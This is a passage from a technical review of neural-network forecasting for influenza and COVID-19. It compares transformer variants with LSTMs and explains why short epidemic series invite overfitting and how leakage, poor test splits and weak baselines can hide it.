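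Wu and colleagues gave the encoder ten weeks of ILI data and trained the decoder to predict the next four. During training, the decoder's inputs were weeks 10 to 13 and its targets were weeks 11 to 14. A forecaster in week 10 doesn't yet have data for weeks 11 to 13, so in real use the network would have to use its own forecast for each week as input for the next. Wu and colleagues evaluated the transformer on one-week-ahead forecasts, where errors cannot compound.

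| Model | Correlation with observed ILI | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.769 | 1.020 |
| LSTM | 0.924 | 0.807 |
| GRU encoder-decoder with attention | 0.920 | 0.642 |
| Transformer | 0.928 | 0.588 |

The transformer's error was 27% lower than the LSTM's and 8% lower than that of the GRU network, which had a simpler kind of attention. The three networks' correlations were almost equal. Correlation is unaffected by errors in a curve's overall level and scale, so the LSTM probably followed the rises and falls about as well as the transformer but misjudged their size more often. Wu and colleagues give a single figure for each model and don't report how much it varies between training runs, so the 8% gain may not be reliable.

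The 42% improvement over ARIMA is even less certain. Wu and colleagues say ARIMA forecast four weeks ahead, but they don't make clear whether they scored it on the first week or on all four. In Lee and colleagues' tests, ARIMA's one-week error was about the same as that of Wu and colleagues' transformer, and even the GRU encoder-decoder had an error above 1 at four weeks. The two teams tested different seasons, but Wu and colleagues' ARIMA error of 1.020 looks more like a four-week result than a one-week one.

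Wu and colleagues also compared the transformer with ARGONet, an established model that used Google searches and data from other states. The two performed about equally well. The transformer had a higher average correlation (0.931 against 0.912), but ARGONet had a lower error (0.550 against 0.593).

Richer inputs did little to improve the forecasts. Adding the week of the year and the recent changes in ILI lowered the transformer's error from 0.588 to 0.585. Wu and colleagues then replaced each week's count with a list of 2 to 32 counts ending with that week's. They expected these lists to reveal more about the underlying epidemic, but the best length, eight, gave an error of 0.605, and 32 gave 0.804.

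A later comparison also found a small lead for the transformer. Agyemang, Rodrigo and Agbenyeavu (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures*, trained several networks on monthly American influenza A counts and tested them on the 12 months of 2023. With counts scaled between 0 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.043 for the transformer, 0.049 for a GRU and 0.055 for an LSTM. The GRU's standard error was 0.010, larger than the gap between its error and the transformer's. They calculated the networks' squared errors on scaled data and ARIMA's on raw counts, so those errors don't support their conclusion that all the networks clearly beat ARIMA. On Theil's U, which hardly depends on the scale and is better when lower, ARIMA scored 0.466 and the transformer 0.469.

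### Patches of several weeks

A single week's count contains little information, since 200 admissions can occur while an epidemic is growing or shrinking. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, therefore built PatchTST, a transformer whose tokens are patches of several consecutive time steps. By default, a patch is 16 steps long and starts eight steps after the previous one. A 52-week window gives six patches, with the last value repeated to fill the final one. Attention then scores 36 pairs of tokens, compared with 2,704 if each week were its own token.

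The network turns each patch into a token by taking weighted sums of its 16 counts, using learned weights. For example, a sum with a weight of 1 on the last week, −1 on the week before and 0 on the rest measures the latest change. Each place in the patch has its own weights, which account for the order of the weeks within it, so the position encoding only has to distinguish the six patches.

PatchTST also processes each series separately with the same weights, which Nie and colleagues call channel independence. A forecast for Ohio uses no counts from Michigan, though the network is trained on data from both states. Before making patches, PatchTST subtracts the window's mean from every count and divides by the window's standard deviation, then reverses both steps in the forecast. Two states whose curves have the same shape therefore give the same inputs, even if one has a hundred times as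 many admissions. A record season is also less likely to push the inputs outside the range the network was trained on.

Nie and colleagues tested patches and separate series on national ILI, but only for forecasts 24 to 60 weeks ahead. Averaged over four horizons, the mean squared error was 1.54 with both features, 2.09 with separate series alone, 2.39 with patches alone, and 2.35 with neither. Patches therefore helped only when the network kept the series separate. To limit overfitting on ILI, the researchers shortened each token from 128 numbers to 16. Later pretrained models, including TimesFM, also use patches.

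### One token for each series

An ordinary transformer with several input series puts all their values for one week into the same token. Those values may belong to different stages of the epidemic. Hospital admissions lag behind infections, for instance, so this week's admissions correspond to symptoms that clinics recorded earlier.

*iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by turning the whole window of each series into one token. With ILI, admissions and temperature as inputs, there are three tokens, and attention calculates how much each series should draw on the others. Ordinary network layers handle change over time. One set of weights converts the 52 weeks of a series into its token, and another converts the final token into all the forecast weeks. The first set has separate weights for each week, so iTransformer needs no position encoding.

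This change reduced a standard transformer's mean squared error by 36% on electricity and road-traffic data and by 60% on weather data. Liu and colleagues did not test it on epidemic data. Their electricity data contained 321 related series and their traffic data 862, so attention had many relationships to learn from. An epidemic forecaster may have only ten regions or fifty states. If the only input is one state's admissions, there is a single token, so its attention weight is always 1 and the network has no other series to compare it with.

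### Attention on top of an LSTM

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) keeps a recurrent network, an LSTM encoder-decoder, to capture short-term patterns. It then applies attention to the LSTM's outputs to connect weeks that are far apart (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019, *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*). Because the LSTM processes the weeks in order, TFT does not need a separate position encoding.

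TFT distinguishes three kinds of input: fixed facts, such as a state's population; series known in advance, such as the week of the year; and series known only up to the present, such as ILI. It forecasts each future week directly, so it doesn't need separate forecasts of its inputs, as the iterative LSTM of Du and colleagues did.

At each time step, TFT also calculates how much weight to give each input series. If $\tilde{x}_{tj}$ is the processed value of series $j$ in week $t$, the combined input is

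$$\tilde{x}_t=\sum_j s_{tj}\,\tilde{x}_{tj},$$

where the weights $s_{tj}$ come from a softmax and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for ILI, admissions and temperature would again give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lim and colleagues call this variable selection, and they present the weights as a guide to which inputs matter.

Gates throughout the network let it bypass some processing steps. Each gate multiplies a step's output by numbers between 0 and 1, and the network adds the result to the step's input. When these numbers are near 0, the input stays almost unchanged. Lim and colleagues included gates because a simpler model can work better when data are few or noisy. But the network learns the gate settings from the same small dataset, so it may still overfit. The output layer produces quantiles, as in the LSTM networks that Wang and colleagues trained.

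### What a transformer has to learn from the data

Jafari and colleagues compared these designs on one-to-four-week forecasts of regional ILI, using the same 52-week windows as their LSTM tests. The table gives the mean squared error on later weeks from the same regions.

| Model | 1 week | 4 weeks | Average of weeks 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| Direct LSTM | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
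| TFT | 0.163 | 0.734 | 0.454 |
| iTransformer | 0.162 | 0.784 | 0.471 |
| Standard transformer | 0.202 | 0.898 | 0.548 |

The standard transformer's average error was 22% higher than the LSTM's, whereas Wu and colleagues found the reverse. PatchTST, which changes the tokens, removed this disadvantage but beat the LSTM by only 2%. TFT and the LSTM were equal at four weeks, so adding attention to a recurrent network brought no visible gain. Jafari and colleagues did not test TFT fully, because they gave it no fixed facts and no inputs known in advance.

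The standard transformer's weakness makes sense given how little its design encodes about time. An LSTM processes the weeks in order, and its forget gate can reduce the influence of older ones. Before training, a transformer's attention scores are all similar, so each week in a 52-week window gets about 2% of the weight, however recent it is. The transformer has to learn from examples that recent weeks usually matter most.

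Attention connects any two weeks in a single step, whereas in a recurrent network the effect of a count from a year ago has to persist through 52 updates. This advantage depends on having enough examples to learn which distant weeks are useful. Vaswani and colleagues trained their English–German translator on 4.5 million sentence pairs. Ten regions with 1,000 weeks of ILI data each give fewer than 10,000 windows, most of which overlap heavily.

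The ranking changed with even less data. Jafari and colleagues also forecast influenza admissions from about three years of regional data and added a very small LSTM to the comparison. The small LSTM had the lowest error of the single models that used admissions alone, and PatchTST's error was 38% higher. The full-sized LSTM's error was 26% higher than the small one's, so the number of weights mattered as well as whether the model was designed to process data in order.

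Recurrence was less helpful in another test. When Jafari and colleagues forecast ILI in regions left out of training, PatchTST had an average error of 0.449, TFT 0.502 and the LSTM 0.609. PatchTST may have done better partly because it rescales each window, which removes differences in level between regions.

### When a long input window helps

The last few weeks show the current level of an epidemic and how fast it is growing, which is most of what a forecast for next week needs. A year of data can also show how high admissions were at this point last winter, how large the last season was and whether reports dipped around Christmas. This information should matter more for forecasts four weeks ahead than one week ahead, because the current trend has more time to change.

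A network can also learn the usual shape of a season from its training examples, even if its window is shorter than a season. More years of training data can therefore help without a longer window. In a six-month test, Jafari and colleagues trained TFT on either three or twenty years of ILI data. The longer history reduced the four-week-ahead error from 1.036 to 0.746 but raised the one-week-ahead error from 0.077 to 0.099.

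A long window also reduces the number of examples. With 200 weeks of admissions and a four-week target, a 10-week window gives 187 examples, a 52-week window gives 145 and a 104-week window gives 93. Old disruptions also stay in the inputs for longer. For instance, a 52-week window ending in early December 2021 covered a winter with almost no influenza.

In tests on ILI data, windows longer than about a year brought little benefit. When Nie and colleagues used PatchTST to forecast 24 weeks ahead, the mean squared error fell from 3.06 with a 24-week window to 1.28 with 48 weeks, then rose to 1.52 with 104. The LSTM of Lee and colleagues, which made much shorter forecasts, also lost accuracy with its longest window. Wu and colleagues used 10 weeks and Jafari and colleagues used 52, but neither group reports how a standard transformer's accuracy changes between those lengths.

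Results from other fields are a poor guide to choosing the window length for ILI forecasts. On hourly traffic data, PatchTST kept improving as Nie and colleagues extended the window from 24 to 336 hours. The 336-hour window contains 14 daily cycles, while 336 weeks of ILI contain only six yearly cycles and take up a third of a 1,000-week series. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, it is safer to start with about ten weeks and extend the window towards a year only if the error falls in several validation seasons.

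## Why short epidemic series lead to overfitting

A neural network overfits easily when it has many weights and few independent observations to learn them from. The ILI series that researchers often use to compare forecasting networks has 966 weekly values, from 2002 to 2021. The other series in the comparison, which include road traffic, electricity use and weather, have 17,420 to 52,696 time steps, according to *Rethinking Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026). So epidemic forecasters often borrow designs that worked well on series 18 to 55 times as long.

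### Counting the weights

The number of weights in an LSTM layer follows from its equations. If the layer has $h$ units and $d$ input series, the forget gate of each unit needs $h$ weights for the previous hidden states, $d$ weights for the inputs and one constant. The forget gates of all the units together need $h(h+d)+h$ numbers. The input gates, the output gates and the candidate values each need the same number again, so the total is

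$$4\bigl(h(h+d)+h\bigr).$$

With 64 units and one input series, this gives $4(64\times 65+64)=16{,}896$. Doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of weights.

| Units | Weights, one input series | Weights per week in a 1,000-week series |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,352 | 4 |
| 64 | 16,896 | 17 |
| 128 | 66,560 | 67 |
| 500 | 1,004,000 | 1,004 |

Published networks cover this whole range. *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025) uses a layer of 32 units, modelled on an LSTM from earlier COVID-19 and influenza ensembles. In *LSTM-based recurrent neural network provides effective short term flu forecasting*, Amendolara, Sant and colleagues (2023) predicted ILI in New England with three layers of 500 units that process the window forwards and backwards. If each direction has its own 500 units, the network has about 14 million weights.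 In most tests, they trained it on 540 weeks of data.

These counts exaggerate the danger because they don't measure capacity, the range of patterns that a network can fit in practice. Training starts from small random weights and often stops before they have moved far, so a large network may use little of its flexibility. In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) trained an image-generating network on whole influenza seasons, with weeks along one side of the image and states along the other. Such networks usually have millions of weights, and there were only 20 samples of real surveillance data. Yet when the network was trained on those 20 alone, its total WIS over two seasons was only 9% worse than with the best mixture of real and simulated seasons, and 2% better than with 1,240 simulated seasons alone.

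### Counting the independent observations

A thousand weekly counts contain much less information than a thousand independent observations, because each count resembles the one before. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would contain as much information as the series.

The usual formula comes from estimating an average. The average of $n$ independent values with variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Now suppose that neighbouring weeks have correlation $r$, weeks two apart have correlation $r^2$, and so on. In a long series, this multiplies the variance of the average by

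$$1+2(r+r^2+r^3+\dots)=\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

The correlated series is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent values, which is the approximation in *Accounting for Autocorrelation*. With $r=0.9$, 1,000 weeks are worth about 53. With $r=0.95$ they are worth only 26, so the answer depends heavily on a correlation that the forecaster must estimate from the same short series. Influenza also has a yearly cycle, which the formula ignores.

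Adding more states helps less than their number suggests. If every pair of $k$ states has correlation $\rho$, the average over the states is as precise as an average over

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 50 states and a correlation of 0.8, this is $50/40.2$, or about 1.2. Even an unlimited number of such states would be worth only 1.25. The assumed correlation is realistic, since Lemaitre and Lessler found an average of 0.833 between states' admissions in the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons. Combining the two formulas, 50,000 state-weeks are worth about 65 independent observations.

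These formulas don't limit the number of weights that can be estimated from such data to 65, because both concern the precision of an average, and other quantities have other effective sample sizes. For the correlation between two series, climpred's *Effective sample size* replaces $r$ with the product of the two series' autocorrelations. If both are 0.9, 1,000 weeks count as 105 observations instead of 53. Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, studied how many independently varying patterns a set of correlated places contains. One of their measures, based on how the variance divides among the patterns, gives about 1.5 for the 50 states.

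Forecasting one week ahead is a more favourable case. The simplest autoregression predicts next week's deviation from the average as $r$ times this week's deviation. The standard error of the estimated $r$ is about $\sqrt{(1-r^2)/n}$, or 0.014 with $r=0.9$ and 1,000 weeks. Although the weekly counts are strongly correlated, all 1,000 weeks help to estimate $r$, because part of each count is new and cannot be predicted from the previous week. But the autoregression has only one weight to estimate, while an LSTM with 16,896 weights has to learn all of them from the same 1,000 weeks.

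### One peak per season

An influenza season usually has one main peak, so a series provides about one observation of peak timing and size per season. A 1,000-week series covers about 19 seasons. *Incorporating Expert Guidance in Epidemic Forecasting* (2021) describes how the training objective of EpiDeep, an influenza network, also depends on the number of seasons. To predict the value in a given week of the season, the objective sums one error for each past season.

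With only a few seasons of data, an irrelevant signal can fit every season by chance. Suppose a forecaster has four past seasons and wants to predict whether the peak will come before or after New Year. The forecaster tries 20 irrelevant yes-or-no signals, such as whether October was warm. If each signal is as random as a coin toss, the chance that it separates early from late seasons without a mistake is $2\times(1/2)^4$, or one in eight. On average, two or three of the 20 will fit perfectly. With 19 seasons, the chance for each signal falls to one in 262,144. A network can combine its inputs into far more than 20 rules, although it does not test signals one at a time.

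Google Flu Trends, which estimated ILI from internet searches, is an early and famous case of this problem. Google's engineers compared about 50 million search terms with 1,152 weekly figures from nine regions, covering about four winters, and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. Some highly ranked terms, such as those about high-school basketball, matched only because basketball season is also in winter. The model missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached about twice CDC's figures. Overfitting probably explains only part of these errors, because people also search differently when influenza is in the news. *Dynamic Virtual Graph Significance Networks for Predicting Influenza* (2021) names unreliable search data as a common weakness of such models.

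Different states provide some extra evidence about peaks because their epidemics are not identical. In 2023–24, for example, Florida had far more early admissions than its neighbours. But a new strain or a mild winter usually affects many states at once, so data from 50 states over four seasons provide much closer to four independent examples than to 200.

For forecasts one week ahead, counting each season as a single example understates how much data there is to learn from. Each week is an example of what followed a given level and recent change, and these examples are much less alike than the counts themselves. If this argument is right, extra seasons should help long forecasts more than short ones. In the TFT results of Jafari and colleagues, a longer history improved the four-week forecasts but not the one-week ones. This fits the prediction, though a six-month test is weak evidence.

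### Results with more and less training data

Amendolara and colleagues trained their LSTM on three different stretches of 400, 540 and 700 weeks and averaged the absolute errors for each length.

| Training weeks | 1 week ahead | 5 weeks ahead | 10 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.512 | 0.620 | 0.617 |
| 540 | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.508 |
| 700 | 0.419 | 0.614 | 0.642 |

Training on 540 weeks gave clearly better forecasts than training on 400, but training on 700 brought no further gain. The choice of weeks mattered as much as their number, since the error of one-week forecasts ranged from 0.337 to 0.663 among the 400-week stretches. The test data also differed each time, and only about two years remained for testing after 700 training weeks, so the apparent loss of accuracy between 540 and 700 weeks is hard to interpret. Amendolara and colleagues found no significant difference between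 the two lengths in one-week forecasts.

A COVID-19 experiment shows a much steeper improvement. In *A Comparative Study on Deep Learning Models for COVID-19 Forecast*, Guo, Lin and Meng (2023) trained a 100-unit LSTM on the first 220, 240 or 260 days of worldwide cases in 2021 and forecast the rest of the year. The error fell from 18.7% to 10.3% and then to 8.2%. The network used 100 days to predict the next 100, so the first 20 extra days nearly doubled the number of training windows, from 21 to 41. Those days also gave the network another example of a wave turning downwards, because the 220-day period ended on August 8, just before a peak in the middle of that month. The later forecasts were also shorter, which probably made them easier.

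More training data does not always improve forecasts. *A Novel Matrix Profile-Guided Attention LSTM Model for Forecasting COVID-19 Cases* found no association between accuracy and the size of the training set for American COVID-19 data. This may be because the epidemic behaved differently when the older data were collected.

### When the epidemic changes

A model's error can rise on new data even if it has not overfitted, because the relationships it learned may no longer hold. New variants spread faster, immunity builds up and fades, people change their behaviour, and health services test more or less. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift.

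Immunity alone can greatly change how fast an outbreak grows. In the SIR example with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.25$ per day, an outbreak grows about 5.8-fold in a week if everyone is susceptible, but only doubles if 30% of people are immune. A rule that a neural network learned from the first outbreak would badly overestimate the second. Changes in testing have a similar effect on the counts. Ray and colleagues had to scale up the FluSurv-NET admission rates by a different factor for each season, with larger factors in the earlier seasons because FluSurv-NET had missed a larger share of influenza patients.

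In principle, it is simple to separate the two problems. Let $E_{\text{train}}$ be the error on the training data, $E_{\text{new}}$ the error on later data, and $E_{\text{same}}$ the error on fresh data from an epidemic that follows the same process as the training data. Then

$$E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{train}}=\underbrace{(E_{\text{same}}-E_{\text{train}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{(E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{same}})}_{\text{distribution change}}.$$

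$E_{\text{same}}$ is unknown for a real epidemic because nobody can observe the winter of 2022–23 a second time. Agyemang and colleagues, for instance, report that their LSTM had a mean squared error of 0.0039 in training and 0.0545 in testing, 14 times as large. The test year was 2023, soon after the pandemic had disrupted influenza, so some of the gap may come from distribution change.

Simulated epidemics avoid this difficulty because the researcher controls the process. With synthetic data, *A model learning framework for inferring the dynamics of transmission rate* (2024) compared networks of different sizes over 20 random starts. A two-layer network with four neurons had a lower median test error than larger networks, and more training samples reduced the error further. One would expect both effects from overfitting.

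Forecasters can isolate the effect of distribution change in real data by keeping a trained model fixed and tracking its accuracy over a long period. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) did this with a language model trained to classify the trend in each state's COVID-19 admissions into five categories, from a substantial fall to a substantial rise. It trained the model on data up to May 2021 and kept the weights fixed until December 2022.

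| Period | Fixed weights | Weekly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Late Alpha to Delta | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| Omicron BA.1 | 0.713 | 0.700 |
| Omicron BA.2 | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Omicron BA.5 | 0.431 | 0.460 |
| Omicron BQ.1 | 0.456 | 0.490 |

The figures are the shares of trends that each version classified correctly. The fixed model's accuracy was highest in the BA.1 period, more than six months after training ended, and then dropped sharply with BA.5. Overfitting should have lowered its accuracy from the first new week. The weights were the same throughout, so the drop must come from a change in the data. Trends may have been harder to classify with BA.5, which would explain part of the drop, since the accuracy of CDC's ensemble also fell, from 0.469 with BA.2 to 0.139.

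Retraining every week helped only slightly in the last two periods. Lu and colleagues had more success by keeping the weights fixed and adding past forecasts, their outcomes and the lessons from them to the model's input. This raised accuracy in the BA.5 period to 0.563. It also let the model recover in two weeks instead of five after a new variant became dominant.

Policy changes can have a similar effect. When case numbers rise, people become more careful and governments impose restrictions, which lowers later case numbers. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) points out that this feedback breaks the learned relationships just when officials most need a forecast. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) gave a pretrained model the date of a policy change. This cut the error of forecasts made shortly before the change by about 25% without retraining, so that part of the error came from missing information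 about the change. In practice, a forecaster could use the date only if the government had announced the policy in advance.

Overfitting and changes in the epidemic can call for opposite responses. Adding older seasons to the training data reduces overfitting but can make a model slower to adjust when the epidemic has changed. Regular retraining adds recent data and enlarges the training set, so its benefits do not show which problem was worse. In *A Forecast Model for COVID-19 Spread Trends Using Blog and GPS Data*, repeatedly retrained models beat models trained once on a fixed period, when forecasting 7, 14 and 21 days ahead, but either the newer data or the larger training set could explain the result.

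### Signs of trouble in training and in forecasts

One warning sign of overfitting is that the results depend on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. When data are scarce, many different sets of weights fit the past about equally well but can disagree about the future, so a single training run may look good or bad by luck. The variation is sometimes modest but still larger than many of the differences between competing networks. For example, Agyemang and colleagues report a spread of 0.007 around their LSTM's average test error of 0.055, or about 13%.

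Another sign is a forecast that mostly copies the last value. On a chart, the predicted curve looks like the observed curve moved one week to the right. This can seem impressive because, if the week-to-week autocorrelation $r$ is 0.9, the copied values have a correlation of 0.9 with the observed ones. In the simple autoregression above, copying gives a mean squared error of $2(1-r)\sigma^2$, or $0.20\sigma^2$, and the best possible forecast gives $(1-r^2)\sigma^2$, or $0.19\sigma^2$. A network can thus get within about 5% of the optimum just by copying the last value.

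A network falls back on copying the last value when it has found no other pattern that holds up on the validation data, so copying is not itself overfitting. To detect copying, researchers need to score the last-value forecast on the same test data. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) makes this point about share prices, where an LSTM's error means little without such a comparison. In *Forecasting COVID-19 Case Counts Based on 2020 Ontario Data* (2023), a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in its input, had learned more than copying, since its average error was 11.1%, against 14.4% for the last-value forecast.

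Missed turning points are a third sign, though an ambiguous one. In most weeks of a season the current trend continues, so a network can keep its average error low by extending it. The training data contain few peaks, and the network may learn the date of a past peak instead of what preceded it. Cherukuri and colleagues suspect that their LSTM missed the 2023–24 peak because they had trained it only on the season before, and they suggest adding several seasons from before and after the pandemic. But other kinds of model miss turning points too. Rodríguez and colleagues note that even the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts sometimes fell short when trends changed.

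The clearest sign of overfitting during training is that validation error stops improving after very few passes through the data. Forecasters often use early stopping, which ends training at that point and keeps the weights with the lowest validation error. If those weights come from one of the first passes, later training mostly fit details that did not carry over to the validation data.

### Six models of COVID-19 in Lebanon

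*Weekly Nowcasting of New COVID-19 Cases Using Past Viral Load Measurements* (Khalil, Al Handawi and colleagues, 2022) shows several of these signs. It predicted Lebanon's average daily cases over the next seven days from recent case counts and the average amount of virus in positive tests at a large Beirut hospital. When patients' samples contained more virus, national cases tended to rise about three weeks later.

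They trained six models on the 230 days from March 2 to October 17, 2020, and tested them on the next 44 days. They then retrained the models on both periods with the same settings and tested them on the 106 days from December 1, 2020 to March 16, 2021. The three neural models were an LSTM encoder-decoder, a stacked LSTM and a feedforward network, which has no recurrence. The others were gradient boosting, polynomial regression and support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set size. The table gives mean squared errors on standardised case counts.

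| Model | Training, first period | Test, Oct–Nov | Training, both periods | Test, Dec–Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.571 |
| Stacked LSTM | 0.384 | 0.027 | 0.781 | 0.326 |
| Feedforward network | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.255 |
| Support vector regression | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.005 | 0.168 |
| Polynomial regression | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.160 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.000002 | 0.326 | 0.000002 | 1.445 |

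In the first test, both LSTMs were more than three times as accurate as the two regressions. In the second, the regressions were the best of the six models, with a typical error of about 240 cases a day, compared with 450 for the encoder-decoder. Both regressions were linear, the simplest form they could take. The search for the best settings had chosen degree one for the polynomial.

Early stopping chose the weights from pass 31 for the encoder-decoder, pass 1 for the stacked LSTM and pass 4 for the feedforward network. Khalil and colleagues set training to continue until 200 passes brought no improvement, so each model went 200 more passes without improving. The stacked LSTM had three layers of 2,500 units, or about 125 million weights, for 230 days of data. With 64 examples in a batch, one pass made at most four small adjustments to the weights, which left them close to their random starting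 values. Its error was 14 times as large in training as in the first test, so it had hardly learned the training data. The first test covered only 44 days, or about six separate weeks, so the model's good score there may well be luck.

Gradient boosting, which is not a neural network, overfitted most clearly. It reproduced the training data almost exactly but had by far the largest error in both tests. Its settings allowed up to 5,000 trees, and it used the past 36 days, while the other models used six.

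All six models did worse in the second test, which suggests that the winter was harder to predict or that the epidemic had changed. The errors of the two linear models roughly doubled, while the encoder-decoder's error grew 23-fold, which a harder period alone is unlikely to explain. Random variation adds some doubt, because Khalil and colleagues trained 30 copies of each model that had a random element and kept the one with the lowest training error, which can favour the copy that overfitted most.

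Khalil and colleagues then developed the encoder-decoder again, this time using both earlier periods to choose its settings. Both versions learned their weights from those two periods, so only the choice of settings changed. The error in the last period fell from 0.571 to 0.106, which was better than either regression's original score. Khalil and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks generalise better with more training data, but the improvement shows how much a large network can depend on settings chosen from a few months of data.

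The models from the first training period were also applied to hospital data from Massachusetts. Support vector regression did best, while gradient boosting and the stacked LSTM failed to follow the trend.

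## How test design can hide overfitting

In the Lebanese study by Khalil and colleagues, the LSTMs looked best in the first test, and only a second test showed how fragile they were. Many retrospective studies run a single test, and its design can hide overfitting completely. The most common cause is leakage, which means training or testing a model with information that would not have been available when the forecast was made. Leakage can lower a network's test error, but the network loses that accuracy in real use because the information is missing.

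### Random splits

Common machine-learning tools assign examples to the training and test sets at random. That works when the examples are independent, but windows cut from one series overlap. With a 52-week input and a four-week target, each window covers 56 weeks and shares 55 of them with the next. If a researcher puts a random fifth of the windows in the test set, about 96% of those test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

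If a test window has weeks 101 to 104 as its target, the windows on either side have weeks 100 to 103 and weeks 102 to 105. Training on either one therefore fits the network to three of the four values it will be tested on. A network that had memorised its training data would do very well on this test but forecast the next winter badly. A chronological split prevents this overlap, provided that no training target extends past the cut-off date.

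A test on held-out regions still needs a chronological split, because epidemics in different states rise and fall largely together. A network trained on nine regions through one winter has also learned much about the course of that winter's epidemic in the tenth. Jafari and colleagues therefore tested unseen regions and later weeks separately.

### Scaling, smoothing and decomposition

Leakage can also happen before the split, while the researcher prepares the data. Suppose a state's admissions never exceed 400 in the training data but reach 800 in the test data. If the researcher divides the whole series by its maximum, the network receives the test peak as 1, within the usual range. A forecaster at the time would have divided by 400, so the network would have received the peak as 2, where the functions inside an LSTM are nearly flat. The test therefore does not show how the network would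 behave in a record season.

Smoothing can give away the answer itself. A centred three-week moving average replaces each count with the mean of that week, the week before and the week after. Suppose a state had 80 admissions last week and 100 this week. The smoothed value for this week then depends on next week's count:

| Next week's count | Centred average for this week | 3 × average − 100 − 80 |
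|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 110 | 96.7 | 110 |
| 135 | 105 | 135 |

A model that receives the average and the two raw counts needs only the weights 3, −1 and −1 to forecast next week perfectly. The earlier small autoregression forecasts 110 in every case. In real use, nobody can calculate this week's centred average until next week's count arrives.

If the researcher smooths the target as well, even random noise looks predictable. Two successive three-week averages share two of their three counts, so they have a correlation of 0.67 even when the weekly counts are unrelated. A trailing average, which uses only the current and earlier weeks, is safe as an input. It still makes the task easier when used as a target, because a forecaster predicting tomorrow's seven-day average already has six of the seven daily counts.

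Some forecasters split a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, then model each component separately. If they decompose the whole series before setting aside the test data, the test data affect the components used in training. Suppose admissions in the first week of January averaged 200 over four training winters and reached 700 in the test winter. The seasonal value for that week, averaged over all five winters, is 300 instead of 200, so the network is trained with information about the large test winter. Decomposing each input window separately avoids this.

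Researchers can check for all these leaks by deleting all data after a forecast date, preparing the remaining data again from the beginning, and comparing the new inputs for that date with the originals. If an input has changed, the original contained information from the future.

### Corrected data

This check misses one leak, because the archived figures may differ from those first published. Suppose true admissions rise by 20% a week, from 100 to 120 to 144, but hospitals have reported only three quarters of the latest week's admissions by the forecast date. The forecaster sees 100, 120 and 108, which looks like a decline. The small autoregression forecasts 102 from these figures and 156 from the corrected ones. If 173 people are admitted the following week, the error is 71 in real time but 17 in a retrospective study that uses the corrected figures.

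Hu, Han and Liu (2026) tested models on influenza admissions as CDC first reported them, in *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*. They defined a surge as a rise of at least 20% over two weeks. ARIMA detected 36% of surges, and ContiFormer, the strongest neural network among their baselines, detected 48%. Their own model, which also receives information about reporting delays, detected 72%. They attribute the missed surges to incomplete recent counts but do not report detection rates on corrected data, so it is unclear how many surges the models would have missed even with corrected counts.

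Revisions to most state-level influenza counts are much smaller than in the example, as Mathis and colleagues found. Publication delays can matter more, as with the variant data that Du and colleagues used.

### Choosing the model on the test period

Even with perfect data, a researcher can overfit the test set by using it to make choices. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good versions of a network, and their test errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean. On average, the best of the 20 will have an error about 19% below the mean, and this advantage will vanish on new data. A researcher can also overfit the test set by stopping training when the test error is lowest, or by picking the inputs that work best in the test.

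Testing on a single wave makes researchers more likely to choose a model that scored well by luck, because all the weeks share the same variant, level of immunity and holidays. A network that consistently forecasts too high will do well if the wave is unusually large. Ten weekly forecasts of that wave for 50 states give 500 scores, but they hardly show how well the network would forecast a small wave.

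### Weak baselines

A poor model can also look good when the model it is compared with is badly tested. Agyemang and colleagues, for example, compared ARIMA's error on raw counts with the transformer's error on scaled counts. If they scaled the monthly counts using their full range, 12 to 151,234, ARIMA's mean squared error of 875 million becomes about 0.038, slightly better than the transformer's 0.043.

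A baseline can also be correct but too easy to beat. Repeating the last value is a reasonable benchmark one week ahead, but repeating a January value through June predicts winter-peak levels in summer. At long horizons, a better benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same week a year earlier. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, found that papers on long-term forecasting with neural networks almost never report this benchmark.

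### The national ILI benchmark

Much of the evidence that transformers can forecast influenza comes from one small dataset, the 966 weeks of national ILI data mentioned earlier. It contains seven series, including the share of patients with ILI and the number of patients. Researchers commonly give a model 36 weeks of data and forecast the next 24, 36, 48 or 60 weeks. *DropoutTS* (January 2026) still used this dataset, training on the first 70% of the weeks, validating on the next 10% and testing on the last 20%.

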